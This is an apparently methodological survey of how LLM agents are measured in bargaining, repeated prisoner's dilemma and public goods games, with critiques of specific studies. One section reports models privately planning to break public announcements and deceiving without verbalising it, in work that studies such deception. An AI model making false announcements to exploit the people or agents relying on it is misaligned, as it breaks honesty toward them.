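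Suppose a mediator asks the buyer for their value and the seller for their cost, then sets the price halfway between the two. If both answer honestly (100 and 40), the price is 70. If the buyer claims a value of 60 instead, the price falls to 50. But if the seller's cost had been 65, the same lie would have prevented a trade worth 35. The mediator could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost (40) and paying the seller the buyer's stated value (100), so that neither side's claim affects its own price. The mediator would then lose 60 on the deal.

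Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a seller's cost and a buyer's value are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no mechanism can complete every worthwhile trade while also making honesty each side's best policy, leaving both sides willing to take part, and running without a subsidy. A failed trade is therefore not always a sign of poor bargaining. When cost and value are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the most efficient mechanism that needs no subsidy trades only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and it secures 27/32, or 84 per cent, of the possible gains. No bargaining protocol does better in equilibrium, so two agents that consistently beat this figure must be revealing more than is in their interest.

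### Scoring a negotiation

The table applies the main measures to a sale at a price of 85, with a cost of 40 and a value of 100.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of negotiations that end in a deal | This one counts as a deal |
| Share of surplus | For the seller, (price − cost)/(value − cost) | 45/60 = 75% |
| Efficiency | Total gain as a share of the Pareto bound | 60/60 = 100% |
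| Concession rate | For the seller, price cut/(previous price − cost) | From 120 to 100: 20/80 = 25% |
| False statements | Claims about one's own value that contradict the assigned figure | Seller: "I can't go below 80" |

Many reports give the share of surplus only for completed deals, which rewards agents for driving partners away. An agent that takes 50 per cent of the surplus and reaches a deal in 90 per cent of its negotiations earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the available surplus on average. One that takes 70 per cent but reaches a deal in only 60 per cent earns 0.42. The second agent looks much stronger if a report leaves out failed negotiations, although it earns less and leaves its partners with 0.18 instead of 0.45. The main score should therefore count a failed negotiation as zero whenever a worthwhile trade was possible.

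Agents can avoid this trade-off between a large share and frequent agreement. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models from 2025 bought and sold items in every pairing, for 15,000 negotiations in all. The best model achieved both the highest share of surplus and the highest agreement rate by opening far above cost and then conceding steadily. A model that conceded quickly had the lowest share and the lowest agreement rate as a buyer. But the prompt advised every agent to open aggressively and pace its concessions, so the experiment measured how well models carried out a strategy, not whether they would have chosen it.

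In a third of the items in that experiment, the buyer's value was below the seller's cost, so any deal would have left at least one side worse off. A high agreement rate is a bad result for these items, and a study should report it separately. Buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4 per cent of these items, and sellers did so in 0 to 2.3 per cent, depending on the model.

Bergemann and colleagues also separated binding offers from conversation. An agent called one function to make an offer and another to send a message, so a price mentioned in passing could not count as an offer. This separation also makes it easier to identify false statements. If a buyer who would pay 100 offers 60, the offer is not a lie, but the message "60 is the most I can pay" is. An experimenter can compare each such claim with the assigned value and report how many are false and how often agents make them. The frequency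 matters because an agent can avoid false claims either by never mentioning its limit or by truthfully revealing it to the other side. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), for example, sellers based on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their reservation prices (the lowest they would accept) early in price negotiations.

### GLEE and its competition

The largest public collection of such games is *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024). It covers alternating-offer bargaining over a fixed sum, price negotiation over a single item, and persuasion, in which a seller who knows a product's quality advises a buyer who doesn't. Its 1,320 configurations vary the stakes, the deadline, whether players know each other's payoffs, and whether they can send free text. In the bargaining games, the prompt describes delay as inflation that makes the money worth, say, 10 per cent less to the player each round.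 Thirteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, played more than 80,000 games against each other, and 3,405 people played against models.

Knowing the other side's payoffs raised efficiency by 7 to 13 percentage points in price negotiation, as one would expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, but lowered it by 1 to 3 points in bargaining over a fixed sum. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this drop occurs only when players can send messages, but in their estimates it is larger when players can't.

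Their fairness score is 1 for an equal split and 0.84 for a 70–30 split, but it is also 1 when the players fail to agree, because neither gains anything. Two agents that never reached a deal would look perfectly fair, so the score is meaningful only alongside the agreement rate.

No model was best against every opponent. Mistral Large ranked eleventh of thirteen as first proposer in the bargaining games, yet it earned more than any other first proposer against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the second role. People earned more than every model when they proposed first and much less when they moved second. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. The correlation between a proposer's opening offer and final payoff was 0.63 when models proposed to people and 0.18 when people proposed to models. But the correlation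 would also be high if responders often accepted the first offer, because the opening offer would then be the final payoff. Measuring the correlation only in games that continued past the first round would help separate the two explanations.

GLEE's organisers ran a competition in 2026 in which agents played against a pool of people, language-model agents and baseline programs. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) entered an agent that followed fixed rules without calling a language model, and used its games to estimate the smallest share opponents would accept. The table gives their estimates for opponents identified as AI agents in games with a known deadline. Their agent's discount factor was 0.95. The theoretical values come from backward induction at the agent's first proposal, assuming GLEE's usual 12 rounds.

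| Opponent's discount factor | Who proposes last | Share theory gives the opponent | Estimated smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Entrant | 12% | 28% |
| 0.8 | Opponent | 33% | 31–32% |
| 1.0 | Entrant | 23% | 51–52% |
| 1.0 | Opponent | 100% | 55–56% |

Opponents who lost nothing by waiting held out for more, so the stated discount factors mattered. The right to make the last proposal had little effect, although in theory it is a large advantage. Opponents were much more willing to accept exactly half than slightly less. In games with hidden discount factors and no known deadline, they accepted 83 per cent of opening offers that gave them half, but only 61 per cent of those that gave them 48 per cent. The two-point difference in money is unlikely to explain that gap, and the opponents seem to have been following a rule about equal splits.

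Playing the equilibrium against such opponents is a mistake. Srivastava and Aglan replayed 4,000 logged games from each of three periods with alternative strategies. Even in replays that took every response from the log, a pure equilibrium strategy and a strategy of insisting on even splits each lowered the agent's payoff ranking by about 5 to 8 percentile points. These figures may be too high, since the one effect that the entrants also measured in live play was about twice as large in the replays. Even so, distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of bargaining skill when the other players aren't in equilibrium.

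Rubinstein's formula also fails at some of GLEE's settings. If only the responder has a discount factor of 1, the formula gives the proposer nothing, and if both players do, it is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Arnold (2026), another entrant, kept the formula in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* but limited its results to between 30 and 70 per cent of the sum.

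### The cost of slow agreement

GLEE's original models date from 2025 or earlier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand was likely to be high or low, and the two sides had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu calculated an equilibrium for each version of the game. In each equilibrium, selfish players with correct beliefs would settle within two rounds.

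When models from every provider played copies of themselves, they reached a deal 98.9 per cent of the time and secured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before discounting for delay. They took almost three rounds on average and kept only 66.2 per cent of the surplus after discounting. In equilibrium, they would take 1.25 rounds and keep 96.4 per cent. The choice of measure also changes the ranking of models.

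| Models | Efficiency before discounting | Efficiency after discounting | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Qwen3-Max and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash both secured 98.7 per cent before discounting. After discounting, Qwen3-Max kept 50.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 79.3 per cent, because Qwen3-Max took more rounds. Whether Qwen3-Max is therefore a worse negotiator depends on whether delay actually makes a deal less valuable. An extra exchange between two programs may take only seconds, in which case the undiscounted figure is the relevant one. But if the prompt states a discount factor as part of the agent's goal, the agent is wrong to ignore it.

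The models gave the stated discount factors some weight. They settled in 2.6 rounds when the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and in 3.4 when both players' were 0.9. The discount factors also explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experimental design produced. This is good evidence that recent models respond to payoffs that exist only in the prompt, at least when they bargain.

In Liang and Xu's self-play games, buyers took on average 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Qwen. The 70 per cent doesn't show that Qwen bargains well, because Qwen played both sides and could be either a strong buyer or a weak seller. Qwen's flagship kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to other companies' flagships, which suggests that it is a weak seller. To interpret a share of surplus, readers therefore need to know the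 model's role and its opponent.

### Equal totals from different trades

The most careful comparison of people and models shows a similar problem with efficiency. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing trades, such as four red chips for three green, and each made three proposals. If both other players accepted, the program picked one at random to make the trade.

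Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people, who earned real money for their gains. Three kinds of artificial player then played the same games from the same starting positions: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent kept a probability for each set of values the other players might have, proposed the trade with the highest expected gain, and ruled out values that contradicted what the others accepted or refused. Every group contained only one kind of player. The researchers calculated the Pareto bound by finding the allocation with the highest total value that left nobody worse off.

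No kind of player averaged more than 80 per cent of that bound. The table gives the results for games with three colours.

| Players | Share of Pareto bound | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

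People and GPT-4o achieved almost the same total gain but traded very differently. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o gave away nearly two chips for each one it received. The total gain doesn't measure this generosity, because a trade adds the same amount to it however the two sides divide the gain. Generosity also doesn't lower a player's own gain much in a group of copies, where everyone receives generous offers as well as making them. It might lower that gain a lot against a Bayesian agent, but the experiment had no mixed groups to test this.

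The lack of mixed groups also makes the Bayesian agents look better than they are. They assumed that a player would accept any trade that gave that player an immediate gain, which was true of their copies. If a person refused a small gain because the trade seemed unfair, the agent would misjudge what that person values.

Qian and colleagues told the models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss. Gemini 1.5 Pro nevertheless lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals in the two-colour game. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are both from 2024, so the amounts are weak evidence about current models, but checking individual trades as well as totals is a method that applies to any model.

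### What a rejected offer means

The Bayesian agents treated a refusal as information about value. Arnold's competition agent did the same in price negotiation, taking a rejected price as a firm limit on what the other side would pay or accept. This inference is sound only if the other player has no reason to hold out for a better price. A buyer with a value of 100 may refuse 85 in the hope of paying 70. The experimenter assigned the values and so, unlike the agents, can distinguish refusals of losing prices from refusals of profitable ones. Allowing only one round then rules out the possibility that a player refused a profitable price to wait for a better one.

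A responder in a one-round game might refuse an offer for several reasons, even when refusing leaves it with less money. GPT-4o refused 15 points in nearly half of Lu, Dhanda and colleagues' ultimatum games, although refusing left it with 10. It may have objected to the proposer keeping 85, acted as if it needed a reputation for toughness, or misunderstood what would happen if it refused. It may also have copied human responders it had presumably read about, since even GPT-3.5 recognized this game by name.

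Different changes to the game test each explanation.

| Possible cause | Change to the design | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Make each token worth $3 to the responder and $1 to the proposer | The agent accepts 25 tokens out of 100, which gives both players $75 |
| Reputation | Compare repeated play with a single anonymous round | Refusals mostly disappear in the single round |
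| Misread rule | State both players' payoffs after a refusal, and check that the agent can repeat them | Refusals mostly disappear |
| Imitation of human data | Use the same unequal tokens in an unfamiliar story | The agent still refuses 25 tokens, as people would in the standard game |

Unequal tokens are the most useful of these changes because an agent that cares about fairness and one that imitates would respond to the same offer in opposite ways. The agent has to understand the exchange rates first, or its arithmetic errors will look like imitation. A selfish agent also accepts the offer of 25 tokens, so the experimenter should add an offer of 10 tokens, which pays the responder $30 and the proposer $90. An agent that cares enough about equal earnings refuses this second offer, while a selfish agent still accepts it.

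An agent that refuses an offer out of fairness may dislike unequal outcomes, or it may want to punish the proposer for choosing one. If the offer is drawn at random and the prompt says so, there is no greedy choice to punish, so only the dislike of inequality remains. Another version of the game lets the proposer keep their share even if the agent refuses. Refusing then makes the outcome more unequal, so an agent that wants equality should accept. An agent that still refuses may be protesting, copying a familiar pattern or misreading the rule.

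The prompt can also produce refusals directly. Sreedhar and Chilton gave some responders a "greedy" personality and counted them as consistent with it only if they initially rejected even an equal split. In a single-round game, rejecting the offer leaves the responder with nothing, so a greedy responder would do better to accept. Researchers who use such a persona need to test the same offers without it before they can attribute any refusal to the model's own disposition.

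## Measuring cooperation, retaliation and broken promises over repeated play

A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but repeating the game can create one because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability d, and the opponent plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. With the standard payoffs, steady cooperation earns an average total of 3/(1 − d) points. Defecting now earns 5 points and then 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation earns at least as much when d is at least 1/2, so a purely selfish agent may cooperate if the game is likely enough to continue.

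Backward induction predicts defection in every round if both players know which round is the last and each is sure that the other reasons the same way. Many opponents don't reason this way. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, an agent earns 14 points by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. Early cooperation is therefore weak evidence of a generous disposition. The last round is more informative because the opponent can't retaliate afterward.

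### Measures of repeated play

An invented game shows how to calculate the usual measures. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C | D |
| Opponent | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | D | C | C |

| Measure | What it counts | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | Cooperation in all rounds | 7 of 10 |
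| Reciprocation | Cooperation just after the opponent cooperated | 5 of 6 |
| Forgiveness | Cooperation just after the opponent defected | 1 of 3 |
| Last-round drop | Cooperation rate in round 9 minus the rate in round 10 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

A single game shows only whether the agent cooperated in each round, so estimating the cooperation rate by round and the last-round drop requires averaging over many games. The reciprocation rate should also exclude the last round. The agent's only failure to reciprocate came in round 10 and probably reflects the end of the game rather than how the agent treats a cooperative partner.

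The name "forgiveness" is misleading because tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score zero, even though tit-for-tat resumes cooperation as soon as its opponent does and grim trigger never resumes it. The experimenter also needs to look at the agent's own previous move to tell the two strategies apart. The table shows what five simple strategies do next.

| Last round (agent, opponent) | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
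|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | D | C | C | C |
| C, D | C | D | D | D | D |
| D, C | C | D | C | D | D |
| D, D | C | D | D | D | C |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result (3 or 5 points) and changes it after a bad one. In the invented game, the agent defected in round 5 while its opponent cooperated, then cooperated in round 6. Of the three strategies that respond to the opponent, only tit-for-tat would switch from defection to cooperation here.

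### Twenty-five models

In April 2026, Affonso reported these measures for 25 models from seven developers. Ten of the study's 38 games concern cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games about contributing to a common fund, and one each about a shared resource, a split restaurant bill and a crowded bar. Sixteen mostly small models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The other nine, all frontier models, played only scripted opponents, with one trial per combination. The prompts included the number of rounds.

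| Model | Games | Cooperation rate | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
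| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of all 25 models, and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest. These rates are averages over all ten cooperation games, although one of the paper's figures presents them as prisoner's dilemma rates.

Affonso describes three last-round patterns. "Terminal cooperators" such as Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperate in most games, "strategic exploiters" such as Gemini 3 Pro cooperate until the last round and then defect, and "unconditional defectors" such as GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperate at all. The patterns match developers less closely than the paper's summary suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half in the last round, while GPT-4.1's fell nearly to zero, like that of the Gemini 3 models.

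Cooperation also fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models and rose with each generation of Google's. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 and GPT-5 Mini 6.3, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8. These comparisons are among the study's most reliable because all six models faced the same kinds of opponents. The larger models show no such trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 and GPT-5.4 48.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro.

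GPT-5 Mini defected about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times as often, but this can't be right, because GPT-4o Mini already defected about half the time. The factor of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

### Whether these are personalities

Affonso calls the results "strategic personalities", meaning coherent profiles that training gives a model. But a model's cooperation rate also depends on its opponents, which is a problem for this reading. In the published counts of round pairs, opponents had cooperated in the round before 72 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's choices, compared with 31 per cent of GPT-5 Nano's. If Opus had kept its reciprocation and forgiveness rates (92.8 and 4.5 per cent) but its opponents had cooperated only as often as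 GPT-5 Nano's, it would have cooperated in about 32 per cent of rounds after the first (0.31 × 92.8 + 0.69 × 4.5), instead of 68.

GPT-5 Nano faced defection partly because it defected itself, and tit-for-tat responds to defection with defection. It is therefore better to compare how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated, and the difference is still large (2 per cent for GPT-5 Nano against 93 per cent for the other model). The 48-fold gap between their overall cooperation rates is specific to this design.

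The same problem affects the 30-point gap between Anthropic's small and frontier models, which Affonso takes as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more. Claude Haiku 4.5 played other models as well as scripts, and its opponents cooperated only half the time. Giving Haiku the same mix of opponents as Opus 4.6 closes a little under half the gap.

Each model's rate is based on 56 to 616 games, and the frontier models have the fewest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 35.7 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of 26 to 46 per cent, so a modest difference from another frontier model could be due to chance.

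The models' habits look stable within the cooperation games, but a personality should also carry over to other kinds of game, and there is little evidence that these habits do. Affonso looked for common dimensions behind the models' behaviour in all the games, and the two strongest together explained about 35 per cent of the variation. Cooperative models did not demand less in bargaining.

Interpreting cooperation as personality also assumes that a model cooperates in the last round because it values cooperation. When points aren't worth money and the prompt states no goal, the model could equally be failing to use the fact that no rounds remain. An experimenter could rerun the last round with an instruction to earn as many points as possible. If the model stops cooperating, it was able to recognize that defection earns more points. If it still cooperates, a comprehension test can show whether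 it misread the game or failed to follow the instruction.

### Recognising a strategy

Affonso found one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, that cooperated less often after its opponent cooperated (14.3 per cent of the time) than after its opponent defected (22.2 per cent), and says this pattern matches no known rule. But win-stay, lose-shift would produce it in an agent that mostly defects. Such an agent gets 5 points when it defects and its opponent cooperates, so it defects again. It gets only 1 point when both defect, so it switches to cooperation. The difference is small, so LLaMA may simply have been playing erratically, but averages that ignore the agent's own last move can't distinguish between these explanations.

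Strategy recognition compares a player's whole sequence of moves with known strategies. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (December 2025) did this with FAIRGAME, a program that runs the same games with different models and in different languages. The researchers first simulated games between players using four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. In some of these games, each move had a 5 per cent chance of departing from the strategy. They then trained several classifiers to identify the strategy behind each sequence. The best, a neural network that reads the rounds in order, was right about 94 per cent of the time on the noisy games. They applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only those in which it gave one strategy a probability above 0.9 for each player.

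Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent). The most common label was "always cooperate" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7 per cent) and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9 per cent).

These shares are hard to interpret because several strategies can fit the same game. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift all fit perfectly. The researchers added rules that give a game every label it fits, and counted each label separately. A fully cooperative game therefore adds to the share for win-stay-lose-shift even though nothing in it tested how the agent reacts to a bad result. A scripted opponent that defects once, in a round the experimenter picks, would separate these strategies much better than a larger classifier could.

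The classifier also has to choose one of its four labels, even when none fits. It may label an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth as a cooperator that made one mistake. The probability it assigns to that label can still be above 0.9, because it only compares the four strategies with one another. The 94 per cent accuracy applies only to artificial players whose mistakes are random.

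The study's most striking claim is that language affects strategy. Its main text reports the most unconditional defection in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, but its appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. The researchers intended the appendix to show the classifier's labels without the added rules, which might explain the contradiction. If so, the labelling method matters more than the language, and neither ranking supports the paper's suggestion that the models absorbed cultural values from their training text.

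The appendix also reports that the agent listed first in the prompt defected unconditionally more often than the second. Both players had the same choices and moved at the same time, so the order of names alone seems to have changed their play. The shares given above for each model cover only the first agent.

When the study scaled the payoffs, GPT-4o became more selfish as they shrank, Mistral Large became less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. In the table printed for the smallest payoffs, the two unequal outcomes are swapped, so it is not the original table divided by ten. This may be a misprint, but if the prompts contained the same error, the best action changed along with the scale.

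### Public goods and sanctions

In a public goods game, several players decide how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The FAIRGAME study used groups of three, in which each player either contributed 10 or kept it. With a multiplier of 2, each contribution of 10 returns 6.67 to every player, including the contributor. Contributing therefore costs a player 3.33, but everyone gains if all three contribute.

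The models contributed more when the multiplier was higher, and less as the ten rounds went on. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff in every condition, by an amount that falls from 6.33 at a multiplier of 1.1 to 0.33 at 2.9, so a perfectly selfish player would contribute nothing. Telling the agents to be selfish reduced contributions to between 0 and 2 per cent.

Sanctions can make contributing the better choice for a selfish player. In the example with a multiplier of 2, a fine of more than 3.33 for keeping the money does this. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let models choose in each round between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. It reported that reasoning models tended to choose the group without sanctions and contribute less.

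The written reasoning of one model, o1-mini, shows how this could happen. It first chose the group with sanctions, writing that it could influence the group for the better. The other members punished it, and it ended the first round with a loss. In round 2 it moved to the group without sanctions, contributed nothing and gained from what others had put in. By round 6 it was citing its "sole experience" of sanctions as a reason to stay away.

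o1-mini's response is sensible given its own payoffs, but it is based on a single round with sanctions, in which the model could have avoided punishment by contributing more. An experimenter could place the model in each group for several rounds before it chooses, to test whether it rejects sanctions or just overreacts to one bad result. Experimenters also need to report contributions separately for the two groups. Otherwise, a model that contributes generously in the group with sanctions but usually avoids that group would look the same as one that contributes little in both.

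Affonso's data give little support to the broader suggestion in the paper's title that reasoning makes models into free-riders. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 per cent with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. Comparing the same model in two modes is a better test of reasoning than comparing different models, which also differ in their training. However, Affonso's games had no sanctions, so reasoning may still affect whether models opt out of them.

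### Plans, announcements and actions

A defection alone doesn't show whether an agent misled anyone. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this by splitting every round into three stages. Each agent first writes a private plan that includes the action it intends to take and what it will announce. The agents then make public announcements in turn. Finally, each agent privately chooses an action, which doesn't have to match its announcement. After each round, the agents see all the results and rate how much they trust one another.

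Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of each condition. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts included an instruction to maximise payout, so the results don't measure the models' dispositions. The published prompts don't include the number of rounds, so backward induction doesn't apply and the study can't measure a last-round drop in cooperation.

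In one of the games, the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive meal is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Switching to the expensive meal adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's own share, so it is always the better choice for a selfish diner. But each diner comes out $3 ahead if all five order the cheap meal, and only $2 ahead if all five order the expensive one.

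An agent makes a planned deviation if it plans to order the expensive meal, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one. The deviation is impulsive if the agent both planned and announced the cheap meal before ordering the expensive one. The table covers the three games with two actions. Its last two columns come from the paper's breakdown of results for groups of identical models.

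| Game | Model | Announcements broken | Share of those planned | Action matched private plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Diner's dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Diner's dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Crowded bar | GPT-5.2 | 49.3% | 32% | 61.5% |
| Crowded bar | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.6% | 74% | 68.4% |
| Crowded bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
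| Volunteer's dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 53.7% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 44% | 64.4% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 65.7% | 87% | 90.5% |

In the crowded bar game, going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the agents go. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, each agent who didn't volunteer gains $1.

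Shi and colleagues emphasise that over 90 per cent of deviations were planned where deviation was most common, but the share was about 79 per cent across all 18 combinations of game and model. The extremes of perfect honesty and near-total deviation came from different models, although they attribute both to the same one. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, while Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6 per cent of its announcements in the crowded-bar game. Each model's rates still varied by at least 60 percentage points between games, so a single "honesty score" for a model would be almost meaningless.

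Agents can break an announcement without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, which left the group with nearly the best possible total. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, and everyone got $2. A study should therefore record how often agents break their announcements and who gains or loses each time.

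Honesty can also increase without more cooperation. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's broken announcements fell from 97 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 100 per cent to 8 per cent. Average payoffs show that by the last round the GPT-5.2 agents were contributing almost nothing and the Claude agents about two of their five tokens, so the agents had become honest about making low contributions.

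Shi and colleagues also mixed models in the same group. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent earned $0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned $2.37 each, and $0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned $2.62 each. The Llama agent did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing every other agent's announcement. The researchers conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk (non-binding messages that have no direct effect on payoffs).

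The behaviour of all-Llama groups casts doubt on this explanation. After the others in these groups announced the expensive meal, each agent gave them an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5 but still ordered the cheap meal. A tendency to order cheaply would explain both this behaviour and part of the losses in mixed groups. The result also reversed when two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, with the Llama agents earning $2.85 more each. Scripting the other players' announcements and varying only those would show whether Llama responds to them.

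### Whether private text records intent

Shi and colleagues call the plans "self-reported" because they need the same caution as reasoning traces. Their protocol also shows each agent its own plan again before the agent announces and before it acts. An agent that has just read "Intended action: EXPENSIVE" may order the expensive meal because those words are in the prompt, so the near-perfect match in the diner's dilemma may partly be a product of the protocol.

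The planning prompt may also encourage deception. It asks separately what action the agent plans to take and what it will say in public, which suggests that the two could differ. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes this experiment, reports that in one-shot games with assigned announcements, most deception occurred without the models verbalising any awareness of it. Asking for a plan may therefore have created the premeditation recorded in the repeated games. But the two settings differ in other ways, and models in the one-shot games may have had intentions that they didn't write down.

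A mismatch between plan and action doesn't necessarily mean the agent acted on impulse, because the prompt also asks how the agent will react to what others announce, but the scoring keeps only one intended action. In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent might plan to stay out unless nobody else offers, hear no offers and volunteer. The study would record a mismatch even though the agent followed its plan. This could partly explain GPT-5.2's 53.7 per cent, which is barely better than chance. Recording a planned action for each possible set of announcements, as in the strategy method, would fix this.

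Experimenters can test how much an agent's written plan affects its action by copying the conversation after the planning stage. One copy continues as usual, a second omits the plan, and a third replaces it with the opposite plan. If the agent still takes the planned action without the plan in view, the plan recorded something that lasted beyond the planning stage. If the agent instead follows whichever plan it is shown, the plan influences the action, but the match between them is not evidence of an intention the agent already had.

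## Inferring motives, beliefs and mistakes from choices

An agent's written plan may not show why it acted, so researchers also try to infer its reasons from its choices. But different causes can produce the same choice. An agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may care about the other player's points, expect the other player to mirror its move, or have misread the payoff table. In a repeated game, it may also be selfish and planning ahead. Economists call the task of telling such causes apart the identification problem.

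Researchers usually look for situations in which different motives, beliefs or mistakes would lead to different choices. For example, an agent might play exactly two rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that it knows will play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and copying the agent's first move in the second.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
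| Selfish, plans both rounds | Cooperates | Defects | 8 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | Defects | Defects | 6 |
| Adds 0.7 of the other player's points to its own | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6 |

The selfish planner and the agent that cares about its opponent make the same choice in round 1, and the two selfish agents make the same choice in round 2, but the choices from both rounds together distinguish all three agents. This works only if the agents never make mistakes. A selfish planner that cooperates by mistake in round 2 looks generous, so the experimenter needs an explicit model of both motives and mistakes.

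### Logit choice

Logit choice, the most common model of mistakes, also works with more than two actions. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action, β is the precision and the sum runs over all the available actions.

A low estimate of the precision can mean that the agent is erratic, or that the researcher wrote down the wrong utilities.

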